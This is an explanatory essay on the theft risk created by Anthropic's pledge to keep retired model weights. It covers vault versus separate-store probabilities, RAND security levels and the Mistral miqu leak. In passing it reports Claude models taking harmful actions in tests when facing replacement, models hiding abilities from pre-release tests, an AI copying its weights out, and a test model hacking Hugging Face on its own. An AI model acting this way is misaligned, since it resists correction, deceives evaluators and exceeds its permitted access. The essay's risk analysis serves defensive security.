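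The list is only a rough guide to what a thief could find. It leaves out models that Anthropic used only internally, and the company may keep several versions of one model. Some partner platforms also set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running on a partner's computers.

Anthropic called the pledge a "small and low-cost first step", which is true of the storage. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about the pledge, reports estimates from three AI models, all below $100 a year for storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, storing 20 models would cost less than $2,000 a year. These are rough guesses, but the true figure could be a hundred times higher and still be small for Anthropic. Security costs far more, but most of that cost is fixed, so the guards, alarms and audits that protect 20 stored models can protect another for almost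 no extra money.

### Häggström's objection and the replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should not have made the pledge, because it could plausibly face a situation in which it should break its promise. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines that Claude Opus 5, which did not yet exist, turns out after release to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it is good at building biological weapons. Tests before release could miss this because a capable model might hide its abilities, and people have often discovered new abilities months after a model came out. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them out of Anthropic's systems.

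A reader replied that Anthropic could keep the dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, let safety researchers study it there, and set a date for deleting it. This plan would make theft much less likely, but deleting the model would still break the pledge.

*Model weight preservation* calls the objection "fairly compelling" and considers a different answer. Anthropic made the pledge partly because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. An unbreakable promise might therefore make it easier to strike deals with an AI whose aims conflict with its developer's. But the essay questions whether an absolute promise is credible, and says one with safety exceptions would probably be more credible. Häggström rejects the whole approach, arguing that people should not have deployed an AI if they have to choose a policy to avoid provoking it.

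The objection exposes a gap in the published pledge, which makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. However, the case for deletion usually weakens with time. If open-weight models match the dangerous ability a year later, deletion will have helped only by preventing theft during that year. The case stays strong if open-weight models do not match the ability, which is more likely in biology than in hacking. An exception could allow Anthropic to delete a model whose theft might cause a catastrophe, if no open-weight model gives similar help. Deletion would work only if it covered every copy, including those on partners' computers.

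Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, supports the pledge but worries that it might not last long enough, because it expires with the company. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic commit to having others take over the weights until they are safe to release. Such a handover would increase the risk of theft, because a failing company has less money and fewer staff to protect its files, and a transfer creates at least one more copy. Anthropic could reduce this risk by choosing and inspecting the new custodian years in advance.

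### One vault or twenty

Suppose that thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking into any given store, an invented figure. If Anthropic keeps all 20 models in one vault, the chance of a theft is 1% a year, and adding more files does not change it. If each model has its own store and the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

> 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%

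Over 20 years, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% for the vault and 98% for the separate stores.

Thieves take an average of 0.2 models a year under either arrangement. They steal 20 models from the vault about once a century, or one model from the separate stores about every five years. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how much a thief gains from each additional model.

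The table applies the formula for added harm, assuming that a useful theft raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people.

| Abilities of the 20 models (invented cases) | Expected added deaths a year, one vault | Expected added deaths a year, 20 independent stores |
|---|---|---|
| Only one is better than the free models | 0.1 | 0.1 |
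| All 20 give the same help | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Each helps a different attacker with a different attack | 2 | 2 |
| Two are useful, but only in combination | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If the models are substitutes, a thief who takes all 20 gains little more than one who takes only the best. Separate stores are then much worse than a single vault, because every break-in yields something useful. If the models have different dangerous skills, the losses add up and the two arrangements are equally bad on average, though a theft from the vault does all the harm at once. Separate stores are better only when a thief needs several models together.

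Anthropic's archive is probably closest to the first row, and may not contain any model that beats the free ones. All 20 retired models are older than Opus 4.5, which open-weight models had matched at hacking by June 2026. The main doubt is about biology, where Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 are probably close substitutes. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did very slightly better than Opus 4 on one biological weapons test. The difference is too small to prove much, but a company that tests only the newest model in its archive could miss a skill that an older one has.

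The number of hazardous files can stay small while the archive grows. If a company retires eight models a year and they stay ahead of free models for an average of six months after retirement, the archive will contain about four models that are still ahead at any time (8 × 0.5), even when it holds 200 files. If free models catch up before retirement, it will contain none. But if one retired model in eight has a dangerous skill that free models never match, the number of hazardous files will grow by one every year. Those exceptions need the most attention, and the EU exemption at least requires a company to judge each model separately, which a single security rule for the whole archive would not.

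### Shared staff, keys and software

Twenty separate stores would rarely be independent. They would probably run the same software, so a thief could use one unknown flaw to get into all of them. The same administrators might manage them, and one system might hold all the decryption keys.

Suppose that each store still has a 1% yearly chance of theft, but that 0.8 percentage points of this come from failures that would open every store at once, such as a bribed administrator. The chance of at least one theft is then about 4.7% a year, between the 1% for a single vault and the 18% for independent stores. The chance of losing everything is still at least 0.8%. If the company separated the models but used the same staff and keys for every store, it would create more places to attack and barely reduce the risk of losing everything.

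Storing a backup to protect a model from loss also increases the risk of theft. Disks fail and buildings burn down, so a company that promises to keep a model for decades needs a second copy. If two sites each have an independent 1% chance a year of destroying their copy, the chance of losing both in the same year is only 0.01%. But if each site also has an independent 1% chance a year of a break-in, the backup raises the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 1.99%, because a thief needs only one copy.

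Encryption eases this conflict if the company keeps the key somewhere else. A thief then has to steal both the file and the key, and if each theft has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of both is 0.01%. The benefit mostly disappears if one employee can reach both. Losing the only key would make the model permanently unreadable, so the key needs a backup too.

### What retirement takes away

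Each stored model can become harder to reach even as the archive grows. RAND lists five settings where a company must protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service and installations at other organisations. A retired model is no longer served to the public, and is usually used much less in the other four settings. The company can therefore take its weights off live servers and remove access from the engineers who ran the service. If these steps cut each model's yearly chance of theft from 2% to 0.1%, to use invented figures again, that chance would fall by a factor of 20.

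These benefits are not guaranteed. Anthropic keeps old models partly because researchers can still learn from them, so some staff may need continued access. In its pledge, Anthropic did not commit to storing the weights offline.

A model can stay on live servers after it retires, as Claude Opus 3 has. It officially retired on January 5, 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) announced that paying users could still use it on claude.ai and that others could request access for their own software. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers. The choice was also fairly safe, since a thief could probably get nothing from a March 2024 model that free models don't provide. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, partly because the cost of serving models grows roughly in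 proportion to their number. If that cost falls and Anthropic brings back more models, they will lose the protection that offline storage could have given them.

The number of people with access may matter more than the number of models. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. The group used the model but did not take the weights. A security chief at another company told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies in the programme, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The arithmetic is the same as for separate stores. If each person independently has a 0.01% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 2,000 people and 0.2% with 20.

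### RAND's limits on copies and access

RAND's security benchmarks have five levels, and limits on copying begin at the second. At that level, a company gathers all copies of its weights in a few monitored systems with restricted access. RAND considers this a precondition for many other kinds of protection.

The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Employees can no longer make extra copies without approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the company records each new copy. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights, 50 access them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on them through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

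That last restriction can make theft very slow. RAND gives the example of a researcher who is allowed to take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, and 50 people would need 20 months. However, a thief might not need the whole file, because a copy that keeps only four bits of each weight can still work fairly well. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. The 50 people would then need only two months.

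The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Much of the dispute was about lost productivity, which is a small concern for a model that no customer uses. A company that can't restrict access to its newest model this tightly can probably still do so for its archive.

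At RAND's fifth level, developers would keep all weights that are not in production on a network with no outside connection. Even approved staff could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level in full, and called for more research on how to serve customers under such conditions. A developer can store retired models offline without waiting for that research.

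A company that archives a retired model also has to find its other copies. RAND warns that thieves can still steal an otherwise well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. By the time a model retires, researchers may have left versions of it on several machines, and moving the official copy to secure storage doesn't protect the others.

### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral, miqu-1-70b, leaked through a customer. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model's files on Hugging Face around January 28, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly".

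Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model because it wanted to start working with a few customers quickly. It finished the main training in September 2023, on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B. The leaked model was about four months old, but Mistral had already moved on to newer models. The company had watermarked the leaked version, which might help trace a leak but could not prevent one. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files.

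The old model was still better than most models people could download. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most early tests. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher.

People began to build on the leaked file almost at once. It was a compressed version with rounded weights, which is inconvenient for further training. By January 30, a user had converted it to a standard format, according to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024). The conversion could not restore the lost precision, but the result worked well enough for people to build other models on it. This supports RAND's warning that a thief may not need an exact copy.

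One developer fine-tuned the model to make Senku 70B and reported a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding (Hugging Face, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*). Another enlarged the model without any training by stacking seven overlapping blocks of 20 of its layers, which produced a 140-layer model with 120 billion parameters (Hugging Face, *miqu-1-120b*). One user liked the enlarged model so much that they considered cancelling their ChatGPT subscription. Its page includes a joking warning that nobody should use it because it contains leaked weights.

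The models derived from the leaked one that lasted longest were for writing fiction. *Midnight Miqu* (sophosympatheia, 2024) is a collection of several models made in March 2024 by merging the leaked model with others. The most popular version showed about 6,570 downloads sometime after December 10, more than ten months after the leak. Another user published a copy of that version on April 23, 2026, according to *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (Featherless, 2026).

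The leak lost its technical lead much sooner. By July 24, 2024, less than six months after the leak, anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2, two models in the same class as GPT-4 (Willison, 2024, *Mistral Large 2*). Both were larger than the leaked model, so people with modest hardware may have had reason to keep using the leaked one. But the version that survived is no longer strong at much besides writing. Puter's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* lists its scores as under 7% on the science questions of GPQA and about 2% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. People still use it because they like its prose, which is little evidence of how useful it would be in an attack.

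The case also shows that a developer's own security cannot protect copies held elsewhere. Mistral had given customers the files, and retiring the model would not have deleted their copies. Anthropic's partners run Claude models on their own platforms, so the risk of theft also depends on whether those partners delete the weights when they retire a model.

Retired models may face a particular risk from employees who are fond of them. RAND explains that spies often recruit employees with a story that suits the employees' beliefs, while hiding whom they work for. Some users are deeply attached to old Claude models, and Mowshowitz quotes people who want Anthropic to publish the models. An employee who shared that view might leak a model without meaning any harm, or believe a spy who claimed to want to save it. This is speculation, but it is a reason to require two people for every copy, even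 when the model seems harmless.

### Stronger intruders, less valuable files

Better AI models make break-ins easier. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, as described in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. An AI company can use its newest model before outsiders can, but an intruder needs only one flaw that the company missed.

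Offline storage makes better hacking tools less useful to an intruder, because someone still has to enter the building or persuade an employee to help. It gives less protection against a thief who has already copied an encrypted file and can wait for a way to decrypt it. Anthropic has used Claude to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack does not break the full cipher, but a company that plans to keep files for decades should expect to replace its encryption at some point. New encryption will not protect copies stolen earlier, though these may be of little use by the time anyone can read them.

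The chance of theft can therefore rise while the value of the stolen file falls. The table shows two invented cases. In both, the chance of theft starts at 1% a year and doubles every year, the stolen model initially gives an attacker an advantage of one percentage point over free models, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people.

| Years after retirement | Chance of theft that year | Expected added deaths if the advantage halves every six months | Expected added deaths if the advantage halves every two years |
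|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The expected harm falls if open-weight models catch up quickly, even though theft becomes eight times as likely, but it nearly triples if they catch up slowly. They would probably catch up quickly with a model that is mainly good at hacking, since they have been doing so within months. They could be slow to match a model with a rare skill in biology, and its developer would then have to keep improving the security of the stored file for years after the model retired.
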